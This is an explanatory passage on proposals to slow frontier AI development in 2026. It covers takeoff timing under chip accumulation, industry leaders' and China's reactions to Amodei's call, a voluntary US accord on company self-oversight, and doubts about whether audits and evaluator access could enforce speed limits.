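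Limiting China's chips would not stop chips from accumulating in America. If the American stock grew by a factor of 2.5 each year and nobody used the extra chips until the slowdown ended, the AI Futures Project's estimate implies that a one-year slowdown would shorten a one-year takeoff to about six months, and a two-year slowdown would shorten it to just over three. Trading takeoff time for time beforehand is worthwhile only if a month during the takeoff is worth less than two or three months before it. In practice, developers would use many of the extra chips for safety research and for customers, but they could switch them to training as soon as the slowdown ended.

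Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that Altman agreed the industry needs to slow down and promised evaluators the same access. This fits his 2023 argument better than it first appears, because he wanted to start early so that development could go slowly once AI became dangerous.

The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia resisted. China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering. The article argues that a slowdown including China would freeze the race while America was ahead, just as China's advantages in electricity were starting to matter. If China expects to catch up, it has less reason than America to accept a limit.

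The American government hasn't set a limit either. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

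ETV Bharat points out that Amodei published his call in the same weeks that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in November that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports much of the proposal but doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He also reports that the evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Without that access, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was keeping to a speed limit.
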